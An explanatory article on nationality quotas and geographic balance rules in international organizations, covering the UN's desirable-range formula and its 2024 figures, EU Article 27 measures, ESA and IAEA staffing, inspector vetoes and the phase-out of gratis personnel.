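# Nationality quotas and geographic balance rules in international science organizations

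## Why international bodies balance nationalities, and the kinds of rule they use

Geographic balance rules make nationality a factor in an international organization's hiring, so that its staff come from many or all of its member states. The strictest are nationality quotas, which set a fixed or maximum number of posts for one country's nationals. The United Nations has had geographic balance rules since the 1940s. Science and technology bodies such as the particle physics laboratory CERN, the European Space Agency (ESA) and the fusion project ITER have their own versions. More recently, governments have allocated seats on AI expert panels by nationality. There are also proposals for a laboratory where several states would jointly develop the most capable AI models, and it too would have to decide whether nationality should count in hiring.

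Governments care a great deal about the nationality of the people in these posts, even though those people are international civil servants who owe their loyalty to the organization. Article 100 of the UN Charter bars UN staff from taking instructions from any government, including their own. If a Norwegian official may not act for Norway, Norway has no obvious reason to prefer a Norwegian in the post to a Peruvian.

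### What states want from the posts

International bodies balance nationalities partly because of money. Each member state must pay an assessed contribution, its share of the budget, and many governments expect jobs in rough proportion to what they pay. Until 1962 the UN used only a country's contribution to work out its fair number of posts, according to the United Nations' *Assessment of the system of desirable ranges* (2018). The economic argument for this is weaker than it looks. Two UN inspectors, Bouayad-Agha and Hernández (1996), pointed out in *Comparison of Methods of Calculating Equitable Geographical Distribution* that about two thirds of international organizations' spending goes on salaries, and that staff spend those salaries where they work. The salary of a Kenyan official in Geneva, for example, mostly benefits Geneva's economy.

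Influence and information are probably better explanations. In *Unpacking the Bureaucratic Representation–Legitimacy Relationship in International Organizations*, Badache (2022) reviews research that treats the organization as an agent to which states have handed power but which they still want to control. A government gets some of that control, and early information, from having its nationals on the staff, especially in senior posts. The organization also gains information, because staff from the low-income countries where it runs projects understand local conditions that headquarters may not.

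Another reason for balancing nationalities is legitimacy. Badache interviewed 46 diplomats, staff members and personnel specialists at the UN Secretariat, mostly without recording them because the subject is sensitive. The diplomats saw a staff drawn from all member states as more democratic, fairer and better at the job. But one staff member told Badache that geographic diversity is "only to satisfy member states' statistics". The interviews are good evidence of what insiders believe, but they don't show that a balanced secretariat does better work.

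The last reason is to assure members that no single country controls the organization. In its first resolution on the subject, in 1947, the UN General Assembly wanted to avoid "undue predominance of national practices" in the Secretariat. This aim can conflict with giving countries a return on their contributions. If posts were allocated in proportion to contributions, a country that pays a quarter of the budget would get a quarter of the posts, which would worry the other members.

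UN agencies have not settled on one formula for sharing out posts among member states. The inspectors Bouayad-Agha and Hernández found that in 1996 the Universal Postal Union counted only membership, which gave every state an equal claim, while the International Atomic Energy Agency went essentially by contributions. UNESCO gave membership 70% of the weight and contributions 30%, while the World Intellectual Property Organization gave membership 25% and contributions 75%. The agencies' founding texts call for equity in staffing, but the inspectors found no definition of it anywhere.

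### The Charter's two promises

Article 101(3) of the UN Charter makes the highest standards of efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in employing staff, and requires "due regard" for recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. Competence therefore ranks above geography, but the ranking often doesn't matter, because when able people apply from everywhere, an organization can choose well and still spread its posts widely. The two aims conflict when the strongest candidate comes from a country that already has many nationals on staff, or when someone narrows the field by nationality before comparing candidates.

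The UN did the latter in Estabial v. the Secretary-General, a case that its Administrative Tribunal, then the court for staff disputes, decided in 1983. The case appears in the *Juridical Yearbook* of the United Nations. Estabial had applied to become director of the division that handled recruitment. The administration never considered the application, because it had reserved the post for candidates from French-speaking African countries. The tribunal accepted that seeking geographic breadth was legitimate, but held that the Secretary-General could not make it the paramount consideration, because under the Charter that was competence. Estabial had a right to proper consideration but not to the promotion. The tribunal awarded only two months' net base salary, which also covered long delays in handling the appeal.

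The judgement rules out using geography to exclude candidates without considering them, but the tribunal also noted that the Secretary-General was free to choose among the candidates. The judgement leaves open how much nationality may count in that choice. "Highest standards" could mean a minimum standard, so that geography can decide among everyone who meets it, or a ranking, so that the best candidate wins and geography only settles ties. A geographic balance rule can have a large effect under the first reading but almost none under the second. Disputes about whether such rules lower quality often depend on which reading people have in mind, though they usually don't say which.

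### Article 27 of the EU Staff Regulations

European Union law makes nearly the same two commitments and adds a prohibition. Article 27 of the Staff Regulations, the law that governs EU officials, calls for recruiting officials of the highest ability, efficiency and integrity on the broadest possible geographical basis. The European Commission (2012) quotes the prohibition that follows: "No posts shall be reserved for nationals of any specific Member State". In a 1993 judgment archived on BAILII, an EU court applied the ban to every recruitment procedure, including those for the top two grades.

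EU courts have long allowed an institution that is short of some nationalities to consider nationality when choosing between applicants with substantially the same qualifications, as the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2018) explains. A 2013 reform went further by letting each institution take "appropriate measures" against a significant imbalance between nationalities that no objective criterion justifies. The Commission set out its own measures in November 2025 in its *General provisions for implementing Article 27 of the Staff Regulations* (2025).

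The 2025 decision rests on a "guiding rate", the minimum share of staff that the Commission thinks each nationality should have:

guiding rate = 0.8 × (country's share of seats in the European Parliament) + 0.2 × (country's share of the EU population)

The formula favors small countries because they have more seats per head than large ones. Malta has 6 of the Parliament's 720 seats and about 0.1% of the population, which gives it a guiding rate of roughly 0.7%. Germany, with 96 seats and about 18.5% of the population, has a rate of roughly 14.4%. A nationality counts as underrepresented when its share of staff in the usual entry grades for administrators stays below 80% of its guiding rate, or about 11.5% for Germany. The shortfall has to last three years in a row among permanent officials, or two years if temporary staff are included. Even then, the Commission may never reserve a post or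 hire someone below the required standard under these measures. A footnote in the decision rules out nationality quotas as incompatible with Article 27.

A year later, as the EU held a large entrance examination for graduates, Euronews' *Can EU recruitment deliver a Commission that fairly represents all 27 countries?* (2026) reported that 15 of the 27 nationalities were underrepresented among entry-level administrators. Of the examination's 174,727 applicants, 79,343 (45.4%) were Italian, according to EconoTimes' *Italy Supplies 45.4% of Applicants to EU Graduate Competition* (2026). Less than 7% were German. The Commission's measures apply after the examination, when departments recruit, so an Italian who passes may still lose a post to a comparable candidate from an underrepresented country. Spain, which was not on the Commission's list of underrepresented states, has challenged the measures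 in court, according to EconoTimes' *Spain Challenges Commission Hiring Measures; Italy Makes Up 45.4% of EPSO Applicants* (2026).

International bodies can sometimes improve their balance of nationalities without lowering standards by attracting more applicants from underrepresented countries. In its 2018 report, the European Commission attributed the shortage of some nationalities to how few people had entered the examinations. For instance, few Dutch, French and German applicants took the examination for generalists, but those who did passed at relatively high rates. The difficulty was attracting more of these applicants, who would have improved the balance with no loss of standards.

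### From eligibility to reserved posts

Some geographic balance rules barely affect the choice of candidate, while others nearly determine it in advance. The mildest, in terms of balance among members, is a rule on who may apply. For its regular jobs, ESA considers only citizens of its member states, its associate members and Canada. According to ESA's *Frequently asked questions*, residence is irrelevant, so living in Paris does not make a Brazilian citizen eligible. The rule excludes all outsiders but gives no member state, such as France or Portugal, an advantage over another.

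Outreach is meant to change who applies. A member of the UN's personnel staff told Badache that when a post opens, they ask underrepresented states for lists of possible candidates, though anyone else can still apply and be chosen. In a vacancy notice for its energy department, the European Commission (2025) encouraged applicants from 15 named countries but said it would not reserve positions for them. The Commission has also agreed joint action plans with underrepresented states. Its *Action plans on geographical balance* presents these as a way to find more candidates while keeping merit first. Outreach is uncontroversial, but its record is poor. The Commission conceded in 2018 that its publicity had not raised participation enough, and its first assessment of the action plans ended with a call for "more cogent measures".

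A rule on interviews is harder to ignore. Under the 2025 decision, the European Commission may require its departments to interview at least one suitable person from an underrepresented nationality for each post. ESA has gone further. Its vacancy notice *Space Transportation beyond LEO Manager* (2021) gives priority on the shortlist to internal candidates, then to outside candidates from underrepresented states. Neither rule determines who gets the job, but ESA's may keep a strong applicant from an overrepresented country from being interviewed, while the Commission's only requires a department to add a candidate to its interviews.

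A tie-breaker rule brings nationality into the final decision. The Commission's version gives preference to the candidate from an underrepresented nationality when merits are "substantially the same". Candidates tie far more often when a panel sorts them into three broad bands than when it marks them out of a hundred, so a panel can give nationality more weight by scoring more coarsely, without changing the rule.

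A target range applies to a country's total number of posts and doesn't decide any single appointment. The UN's desirable range is the minimum and maximum number of posts that it considers fair for one country's nationals, based on membership, contributions and population. The UN chose ranges instead of reserving particular posts for particular states. How much a range affects hiring depends on the pressure to meet it, which seems to be slight at the UN. A staff member told Badache that the policies had "absolutely no influence on any recruitment process" and that no hiring had ever stopped because a country was overrepresented. That is one person's experience, but Bouayad-Agha and Hernández also found no evidence in 1996 that appeals from governing bodies did much to correct imbalances. At the time, the rules covered less than 20% of occupied posts in the UN system, because agencies left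 out clerical staff, translators, short appointments and nearly all posts funded from outside the regular budget.

A ceiling makes the top of a range a hard limit. The Statute of the International Court of Justice sets a very strict one, under which no two of the court's 15 judges may be nationals of the same state. This probably does the court little harm, because it has few seats to fill and there are many qualified jurists. A similar rule would do more harm in a field where one or two countries have most of the specialists.

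The most extreme kind of rule reserves posts for particular nationalities. The tribunal struck down such a reservation in the Estabial case, and Article 27 forbids the practice, but EU legislators have lifted the ban for limited periods when new members joined. In 2010 the Commission advertised four deputy director-general posts that were open to nationals of Latvia, Lithuania and Malta, according to Agence Europe's *Measure to promote geographical balance in high-level posts at Commission* (2010). It reserved far more posts at lower levels. For the ten countries that joined in 2004, it set a target of 2,224 administrators, 867 of them Polish, and placed most of the reserved posts in the entry grades. In January 2017, ten nationalities were significantly underrepresented in those grades, all from older member states. The Commission blamed this partly on the earlier reserved recruitment. One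 level up, every newer member state was short of staff, as was Luxembourg.

Some rules are hard to place on this scale. The UN's Young Professionals Programme, for example, is a yearly entrance examination open only to nationals of countries with too few UN staff or none. It doesn't reserve posts for particular countries, but nationals of countries with enough staff cannot enter the UN this way.

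### Staff, contracts and people supplied in kind

All of these rules concern staff posts, meaning jobs for which the organization chooses the person, pays the salary and can end the employment. Governments also bargain over industrial contracts, and arguments about "fair shares" often confuse the two. Under juste retour (fair return), the principle for which ESA is best known, a member state should get back a share close to what it pays, chiefly in contracts for its companies. This principle concerns where the money goes, and the engineers on the project can be of any nationality.

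A return coefficient measures either kind of balance by dividing a country's share of contracts or staff by its share of the budget, so 1 means exact balance. CERN uses one for staff. A country that pays 10% of a budget and receives 10% of the contracts but only 4% of the posts has a coefficient of 1 for contracts and 0.4 for staff. Its industry ministry and its scientists will judge the value of membership quite differently.

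Members can also contribute in kind, by providing equipment, services or people instead of money. The people are often seconded staff, who work for the organization while a government or home institute remains their employer. That employer has a large say in who comes and usually controls the career they return to. This weakens both the promise to hire the most competent person and the duty to take no instructions from home.

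Some rules mix these forms. When the European Union (2010) set up its diplomatic service, it wanted at least a third of the service's administrators to come from national foreign ministries and at least 60% to be permanent EU officials. The service appoints the national diplomats as its own temporary staff, so they are not strictly secondees. The one-third rule guarantees places to member states' diplomats as a group, so it could be met even if most of them came from a few countries.

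## The United Nations: desirable ranges for each country's share of posts

The UN has used desirable ranges since 1948 to judge whether each member state has a fair number of nationals in the Secretariat, the staff of about 35,000 who work under the Secretary-General. In 1947, the General Assembly asked for a better spread of nationalities but did not define what that meant. The Secretary-General responded by setting a range of posts for each country, as a guide to where to recruit first.

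At first a country's range depended only on how much it paid. In 1962 the Assembly added membership and population as factors, so a state could claim some posts just for belonging to the UN. Decolonization was probably a major reason, because it had brought in many new members that paid very little. The Assembly then changed the weights of the three factors several times, until resolution 42/220 A set the current ones from 1 January 1988. According to the UN's 2018 assessment, the Assembly had wanted to move towards equal weights for membership and contributions, but it stopped at 40% for membership and 55% for contributions, with 5% for population.

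### How the formula works

The UN first works out a midpoint for each country:

midpoint = 0.40 × posts ÷ (number of member states) + 0.55 × posts × (country's share of the budget) + 0.05 × posts × (country's share of world population)

Here "posts" means the number of posts the system covers, rounded down to the nearest hundred. The desirable range runs from 15% below the midpoint to 15% above it.

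In 2024 the system covered 5,100 posts, the UN had 193 members, and the United States paid 22% of the regular budget. The American range came from three parts:

- **Membership:** 40% of 5,100 is 2,040 posts. Divided equally among 193 members, that gives each of them 10.6.
- **Contribution:** 55% of 5,100 is 2,805 posts, and 22% of those is 617.
- **Population:** 5% of 5,100 is 255 posts. The United States has a little over 4% of the world's people, which gives it about 11.

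The midpoint is therefore about 638, and the range is 543 to 734. Nearly 97% of the American midpoint comes from money.

Kenya's midpoint of roughly 13 posts, by contrast, comes mostly from the equal share that every member gets. Its contribution adds only about one post and its population about two. The formula also sets a minimum width for each range, so Kenya's range in 2024 was 5 to 22 posts, rather than the 11 to 15 that a 15% margin alone would give.

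The minimum margin comes from the 1987 resolution. At that time the equal share was 6.8 posts (40% of 2,700 posts, divided among 159 members). The UN wanted a country with only its equal share to have a lower limit of two posts, so it set the minimum margin at 6.8 − 2 = 4.8 posts on either side of the midpoint. It kept this margin for decades while the number of posts and members grew. In Resolution 77/278, adopted in 2023, the Assembly told the Secretariat to recalculate the limits every year. With 5,100 posts and 193 members, the equal share is 10.6 posts and the minimum margin is 10.6 − 2 = 8.6. Subtracting 8.6 from Kenya's midpoint and adding 8.6 to it gives a range of 5 to 22 posts after rounding.

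The minimum applies to every country with a midpoint below about 57 posts, which is the great majority of members, and it makes their ranges very wide relative to their midpoints. Kenya's upper limit is more than four times its lower limit, while the United States' is only about a third higher. A very small state can have from 2 to 19 nationals on the staff and still count as fairly represented.

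Population has little effect on a country's range. The UN Secretary-General's staffing report for 2024 (published in Russian as *Состав Секретариата*, 2025) lists the same range for Canada and India, 73 to 98 posts, although India has more than thirty times as many people.

### Who was over and under in autumn 2024

The General Assembly has an advisory committee of budget experts who examine the Secretary-General's proposals and reports. Their review, the UN's *Composition of the Secretariat* (2025), gave these figures for 31 October 2024:

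| Country | Nationals counted | Desirable range | Distance from range |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 152 | 413–558 | 261 short |
| Japan | 84 | 204–276 | 120 short |
| United States | 435 | 543–734 | 108 short |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 | 36–54 | 31 short |
| Spain | 111 | 61–83 | 28 over |
| Italy | 161 | 87–117 | 44 over |
| Kenya | 88 | 5–22 | 66 over |

The United States had by far the most nationals in this table but was still underrepresented because its desirable range was so high. China had fewer counted staff than Italy, although China's lower limit was almost five times Italy's.

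Keeping countries within their ranges is difficult partly because the ranges can change much faster than the staff. When a country's assessed contribution rises, its range rises with the next calculation. But only 5.3% of the staff who counted towards the ranges left in 2024, so even with determined recruitment, the UN would need years to catch up with a large increase.

A country's range also depends heavily on the weights. In 2018 the Secretary-General presented the Assembly with 16 versions of the system, combining four ways of counting posts with four sets of weights. One set moved 15 percentage points from contributions to membership. Those weights, applied to the 2024 figures, would give the United States a midpoint of about 474 and a lower limit of about 403, so its 435 nationals would put it within range. Another set halved the weight of contributions and gave the other half to countries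 that supply troops and police for peacekeeping.

None of these weights replaced the old ones. The Assembly had already considered changing the weights several times since 1991, and a working group it set up for this purpose reported in 1993 that it could not agree on any conclusions. That isn't surprising, since with a fixed number of posts, raising some countries' ranges means lowering others'.

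Among other UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization uses the UN's three weights, while the World Health Organization gives more weight to population and less to contributions. The International Labour Organization relies mainly on contributions. Of the four, UNESCO's formula most favors countries that contribute little. If the UN had used UNESCO's 1996 weights in 2024 (70% for membership, 30% for contributions), keeping its own 15% margin, the American range would have been about 302 to 408, and the same 435 Americans would have made the United States overrepresented.

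### Which posts count

The ranges cover only what the UN calls geographical posts. Until the end of 2023, these were posts at Professional level and above that the regular budget paid for, excluding those in field missions. Translators and interpreters did not count then and still don't, because the UN recruits them through language examinations open to all nationalities. The ranges also exclude clerical staff, consultants, volunteers, staff lent free of charge by governments, and anyone whose salary comes from the peacekeeping budget or voluntary donations. Those two sources together paid for about 18,000 of the Secretariat's 36,757 staff at the end of 2023.

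Resolution 77/278 extended the system of desirable ranges to regular-budget posts in political missions and peace operations. On 1 January 2024 this added 1,289 posts to the existing 3,813, an increase of about a third. The system still covers only a minority of the Secretariat's staff at Professional level and above, who numbered 13,782 at the end of 2023. About 23% of them counted towards their country's range before the change and about 28% after it.

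A person also counts only while in a geographical post, so a country's status can change without anyone being hired or dismissed. Brunei and Guinea-Bissau stopped being "unrepresented" in 2024 because a serving staff member from each moved from a post that didn't count to one that did. Andorra stopped being unrepresented because an Andorran already worked in a political mission whose posts began to count. Papua New Guinea became unrepresented when its only counted staff member left.

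The wider ranges made the UN's headline figures look much better. *Audit of implementation of the People Strategy in the Secretariat* (OIOS, the UN's internal audit office, 2025) shows that between December 2023 and January 2024, the number of underrepresented countries fell from 39 to 29 and the number of overrepresented ones fell from 30 to 23. The number of underrepresented countries then rose slightly over the rest of 2024, to 31, so all of the year's improvement in that number came in the month when the rules changed.

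Some of the increase in the number of countries within range came from counting people who already worked for the UN. The new minimum width for the ranges also contributed. For the smallest states, the lower limit fell from three posts to two and the upper limit rose from 14 to 19, so a country that had been below or above its range could come within it with no change in its staff.

Counting more posts increased the shortfalls of the largest financial contributors. Their ranges rose with the number of posts, but too few of the newly counted staff were their nationals. Between the end of 2023 and the end of 2024, the American shortfall rose from 26 people to 113, China's from 171 to 258, and Japan's from 86 to 122.

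Adding up the shortfalls of all countries measures imbalance better than counting the countries that fall short, because a count gives a shortfall of one Belizean the same weight as a shortfall of 258 Chinese. The total shortfall rose from about 460 people at the end of 2023 to 654 at the end of 2024. As a share of geographical posts, it was 11.7% in 2017, 12.0% in 2023 and 12.8% in 2024. By that measure, the Secretariat was no closer to balance in 2024 than in 2017. The UN Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) described the results over five years as mixed.

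### Who gets hired

At the end of 2024, the UN had 906 vacant geographical posts and needed 654 more people from unrepresented and underrepresented countries to bring all those countries into their ranges. Their nationals would have had to fill nearly three quarters of the vacancies. In 2024 they made up about a third of outside recruits to geographical posts (35 of 104), roughly the same share as in the two years before. Another 28 recruits came from countries that were already overrepresented.

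Recruitment was also too slow to keep up with departures, mainly because a shortage of cash led the UN to restrict hiring for regular-budget posts. Fifty-five staff from underrepresented countries left geographical posts that year, compared with the 35 recruits who joined, although transfers within the UN made up some of the difference. The vacancy rate for geographical posts rose from 9.6% to 17.7% in a year.

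The UN also published how candidates from each group fared between 2020 and 2024, which gives some idea of whether nationality affects selection. The average vacancy drew 175 applications, including about 29 from underrepresented countries, one from an unrepresented country and 68 from overrepresented countries. Applicants from underrepresented countries succeeded 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those from overrepresented countries and 0.5% for those from countries within range.

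The last step of the process is the most informative, because assessors have already approved every remaining candidate and someone only has to choose among them. Of the approved candidates, 50% of those from underrepresented countries got the job, compared with 46% of those from countries within range and 41% of those from overrepresented countries. This looks like a real but modest preference, of the kind a tie-breaker would produce. It is hard to reconcile with what one staff member told Badache, that the policies had no influence on recruitment at all. But the figures can't rule out that the approved candidates from underrepresented countries were simply stronger.

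Applicants from underrepresented countries won 306 posts over the five years. If they had succeeded only as often as other applicants, they would have won about 218. A preference of this size can have little effect when so few people from these countries apply.

### How the UN tries to enforce the ranges

The Assembly has no strong means of enforcing the ranges. In resolution 77/278 it only encouraged the Secretary-General to work towards bringing every underrepresented country within range by 2030. The Secretary-General in turn uses yearly performance agreements to make heads of department responsible for raising the share of staff from these countries. Their target is for half of the people they select to come from unrepresented or underrepresented countries, according to a statement by the Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of developing countries.

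Member states can't easily tell whether managers meet that target. The Assembly had asked for figures on their progress, but in February 2025 its budget experts noted "with concern" that the Secretary-General's report left them out. A year later the committee's vice-chair made the same complaint about the next report, as an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Fifth Committee, 22nd plenary meeting* (2026) records. The UN's internal plan for geographic diversity had a similar weakness. A working group produced 93 indicators for 28 actions, but OIOS found that they lacked specific targets and a clear order of priority.

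The Young Professionals Programme works more directly, because each person hired through its restricted entrance examination should improve the geographic balance. Its recruits still count towards their country's range if they later move to a post not subject to these ranges, and 146 people were counted this way at the end of 2024. But the programme is small and vulnerable to hiring freezes. It supplied 35 external recruits to geographical posts in 2023 and only 16 in 2024.

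The Secretary-General has proposed lowering the programme's age limit from 32 to 30. The African Group of states objected that this would hurt applicants from countries where people finish their education and gain experience later. The Assembly's budget experts also opposed it, partly because it might worsen the geographic balance, but they supported letting the programme's recruits fill posts that don't count towards the ranges.

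### Whether the UN may reserve a post

Under the Estabial judgment, UN officials may not reserve a post for some nationalities without considering other applicants. The desirable ranges avoid this problem because they have never assigned particular posts to particular countries. A geographic target for managers is probably lawful too, as long as every applicant gets real consideration and the manager weighs nationality only in the final choice.

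The Young Professionals Programme is harder to reconcile with the judgment. It excludes applicants from adequately represented countries, however able, much as the officials refused to consider Estabial. It is probably still compatible with the judgment, for two reasons. The examination leads to a pool of entry-level jobs, while Estabial lost the chance to compete for a specific senior post suited to an experienced official. Able people from the excluded countries can also apply for other UN jobs later in their careers.

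The other difference is that the General Assembly supports the programme and has made rules for it, while in Estabial's case the administration had reserved the post. This is the weaker argument, because the Charter binds the Assembly too. The examination is easier to defend as a way of finding competent people whom ordinary recruitment misses, and candidates still have to pass it.

By the same reasoning, it would be risky for the UN to reserve a specialist post, such as chief statistician, for underrepresented nationalities. Doing so would exclude candidates before comparing their competence, which the tribunal objected to. It would be much safer legally to consider everyone and then choose a Japanese statistician over an equally good Italian.

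### Job cuts and the coming review

The UN has been shrinking since 2025 because of a reform programme called UN80 and a serious shortage of cash. Member states owed it almost $1.6 billion on 1 December 2025. The 2026 budget cut staffing by nearly 19% and abolished 2,900 positions, according to the UN's *Fifth Committee Approves $3.45 Billion Proposed Budget for 2026*. By mid-January 2026 the UN had also approved 1,093 early departures.

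The cuts make it harder to hire new people from underrepresented countries. They affected many posts at the P-2 grade, one of the lowest Professional grades, where young recruits usually start. The UN's draft budget resolution, *Questions relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), asked the Secretary-General to protect early-career recruitment. It also said the UN should screen staff who had lost their posts for vacancies "equally with other internal and external applicants". Outsiders still have some chance, but they now compete with many experienced staff who know the organization.

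Yet the cuts could make the official figures look better, because the ranges shrink along with the number of posts. If geographical posts also fell by 19%, to about 4,100, the American lower limit would drop from 543 to about 436, one more than the number of Americans counted in autumn 2024. If none of them left, the United States would go from 108 people short to one short without any new hires. The actual effect will depend on which posts disappear and who held them. The draft resolution asked the Secretary-General to report on how the cuts change the make-up of the staff.

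The latest published count is from November 2025, before the largest cuts took effect. According to the Group of 77, 19 countries were then unrepresented and 25 were underrepresented. That is two more unrepresented countries than at the end of 2024, but six fewer underrepresented ones.

By the end of 2029, 512 staff who count towards the ranges will reach the mandatory retirement age. If the UN left all their posts empty, ten countries now within range would become underrepresented, including Britain, India, Russia and the Netherlands. The UN estimated that to bring every country within range by then, it would need to recruit 779 people from countries that are below their range or would fall below it. Between 2020 and 2024, it recruited 579 external candidates of all nationalities to geographical posts.

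Resolution 77/278 requires a review of the system every five years, and governments have begun to state what they want from the first one. The African Group wants more posts to count and thinks that balance should apply however a post is funded. It expects the Secretariat to present detailed options at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Russia wants the UN to report the nationality of all its staff, including those outside the ranges. Japan, which has one of the largest shortfalls, has asked the UN to consider geographic diversity when it makes the cuts.

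Nationals of African states made up 35.7% of all Secretariat staff at the end of 2023, probably because large peacekeeping missions in Africa hire many people locally. Most of these African nationals hold jobs that the ranges don't count. A wider count that included local staff could therefore make many African countries look overrepresented, but one that covered only internationally recruited staff and gave less weight to contributions might help them.

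Governments have been slow to make decisions about staffing. The UN's *Human resources management* (2025) records that the Assembly's budget committee took no action in March 2025 on the Secretary-General's report about the make-up of the staff. After the committee's session in early 2026, the EU expressed regret that the committee had again postponed or taken no action on most items.

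## Weapons inspectors and experts paid by governments

Weapons inspectorates find it harder to recruit than most of the UN does. Few people have enriched uranium or produced anthrax in bulk, and most of those who have come from a handful of countries with past or present weapons programmes. The states under inspection often see those countries as enemies. An inspectorate can borrow experts from governments, which is quick and cheap, but those experts are then employed by states with their own interests in the findings. It can also hire and train its own staff, which takes much longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's peacekeeping department and two UN commissions in Iraq have tried different mixtures of the two.

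### The IAEA's own staff

The IAEA is best known for safeguards, the checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Like the UN Charter, the IAEA Statute puts competence first in hiring and geographical breadth second. But Article VII.D of the Statute also lists "the contributions of members to the Agency", which the Charter's staffing clause doesn't mention. A large contributor that wants more posts can therefore cite the IAEA's founding treaty, while at the UN it can cite only the formula for desirable ranges, which the General Assembly could change.

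According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), 72 of the Agency's 180 member states had no nationals among its 1,136 regular Professional staff on 1 June 2025. The UN Secretariat, with more than three times as many staff in geographical posts, had about 20 unrepresented members in late 2024. The difference in staff size explains some of this gap, and the uneven supply of nuclear specialists probably explains some of the rest. Nearly all of the IAEA's 122 developing member states had at least one applicant between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but 44 of them accounted for about 90% of the applications from developing countries.

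The IAEA judges balance by comparing each region's staff with its share of contributions. By this measure, the Far East was 52 people short in 2025 and North America was 31 short. The Agency must apply the measure less strictly than it sounds, because strict proportion would give a much larger American shortfall. The United States paid about a quarter of the regular budget in 2022, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. A quarter of the IAEA's staff would be about 285 people, but only 98 were American, a return coefficient of roughly 0.34.

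The most senior posts follow a different pattern. In 2025 the six deputy directors general came from China, France, Italy, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Four of those countries are among the Security Council's five permanent members. Six open competitions could have led to that result, but an informal understanding among the major powers seems more likely.

The IAEA sends recruiters to member states to explain its jobs and train people for its interviews, but usually only when the host government invites them and pays. This biases its outreach, because the governments that can pay are often those whose scientists already know about the Agency. In the two years to June 2025, it held such events, in person or online, for 15 countries, including Germany, Japan, Singapore and Switzerland. None of the 15 was in Africa or Latin America, and only five were underrepresented.

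In the same two years, the Agency made offers to 41% of the recommended candidates from unrepresented and underrepresented states, up from 21% in the two years before. Managers may have given nationality more weight in the final decision, but the later candidates may also have been stronger.

### A state's right to refuse an inspector

A state under inspection can reject individual inspectors. The IAEA's model agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the Agency to get a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there. Under the IAEA's older rules on inspectors, the state has 30 days to reply. It can object then or later, and the model agreement doesn't require it to give a reason. The Agency must then propose someone else. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member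 countries.

An inspected state can use its power to reject inspectors as a nationality rule. A government that distrusts Americans can turn down one American after another, and the Agency would struggle to prove that nationality was the reason. The Agency's only remedy is a political decision by a board that may include the state's allies.

States' right to object to inspectors also gives the IAEA a practical reason, besides fairness, to recruit from many countries. If inspectors of 20 nationalities can check an enrichment plant, the Agency can easily replace one who is rejected. But if nearly all the people who understand the plant come from three countries, a state could exclude most of them with a few objections.

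### Cost-free experts

Member states also pay for some of the people who work at the IAEA. Cost-free experts have specialized skills that the Agency's staff lack or that its regular budget can't cover. A member state pays all or part of the cost of each expert for between one and seven years. According to GAO, the safeguards department had 35 cost-free experts in 2022. It also had 24 junior professional officers, young people whose governments fund them for about two years so that they can gain experience. The IAEA's nationality figures cover only staff on the regular budget, so they leave out both groups.

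None of these 59 people worked as inspectors. The IAEA seems to let governments pay for analysts, trainers and data specialists, but not for the people who visit other countries' nuclear plants. This makes sense, since inspectors are the staff whom a suspicious state meets. But it doesn't remove the worry about loyalty, because someone who evaluates data in Vienna can affect a finding without entering a plant.

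The department depends on donors more for money and technical work than for people. In 2022 it received $27.4 million in voluntary cash on top of $160.6 million from the regular budget. It also asked governments for help with 410 tasks, such as developing surveillance equipment or analysing samples. The United States took on 105 of these, Russia 12 and China 3. The United States, France, Britain, Japan, Germany, Canada and the European Commission did about two thirds of them. Germany's programme also trains IAEA inspectors to inspect enrichment plants.

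The IAEA relies on voluntary contributions largely because member states have generally let its regular budget grow only with inflation since the 1980s. IAEA officials told GAO that they expected this to continue. This does not show that donors influence the Agency's conclusions about a country, but a government that wanted to dismiss an IAEA finding as Western could point to where the methods and much of the equipment came from.

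### Gratis personnel in UN peacekeeping

In the 1990s, governments lent the UN people free of charge on a larger scale. UN peacekeeping had grown quickly, and its headquarters needed military planners before the General Assembly was willing to pay for them. Several governments lent serving officers, whom the UN called gratis personnel. The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) reports 204 gratis personnel in the Secretariat on 1 November 1997, down from earlier levels. Of these, 130 were in the peacekeeping department and 59 were in the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

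Poorer states objected because a government could lend an officer only if it could afford to keep paying them. Lent officers also did not count toward a country's desirable range, so a rich country could add people in an important department without using up any of its range. In 1998 China, in line with the Group of 77, told the Assembly's budget committee that lent staff, known as gratis personnel, upset the geographical balance, above all in peacekeeping, according to a United Nations meeting record. In 1997 the Assembly's committee on peacekeeping had asked for lent staff to come from as many countries as possible and to stay only for limited periods, according to another United Nations record.

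All UN members normally share the cost of a programme that the General Assembly approves. If a few members supply the staff for free, the others save money but lose some control over the programme. In resolution 51/243, adopted in September 1997, the Assembly declared that such "gratis personnel" were no substitute for staff in authorized posts and that the UN should not seek them for financial reasons.

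The resolution still allowed the Secretary-General to accept gratis personnel in two cases. The first was very specialized work that nobody in the organization could do, for a limited time and only after the Assembly had approved a budget. The second was urgent help with a new or larger mandate, until the Assembly decided how much to spend on it. All other gratis personnel had to leave. The resolution also made gratis personnel subject to the Charter's rules on competence and on taking no instructions from governments, according to a United Nations summary, and it required quarterly reports on any whom the UN accepted. The Assembly followed it with resolution 52/234 in 1998, and the UN's 1999 instruction on gratis personnel implements both resolutions.

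The Secretary-General expected the phase-out to affect some departments much more than others. Four offices with a total of 12 gratis personnel foresaw no harm to their work. The tribunals planned to replace theirs with temporary posts by mid-1998. The Secretary-General warned that an immediate large-scale withdrawal from peacekeeping would "seriously jeopardize" the department's ability to do its job, because many of the lent officers were doing work that the Assembly had ordered. The plan therefore gave the department until the end of 1999. His administration was about to ask for more posts, so this forecast may have been too pessimistic. But the agreements for all but 22 of the 204 people would expire by the end of 1998 unless the UN extended them, so the department had little time to find replacements.

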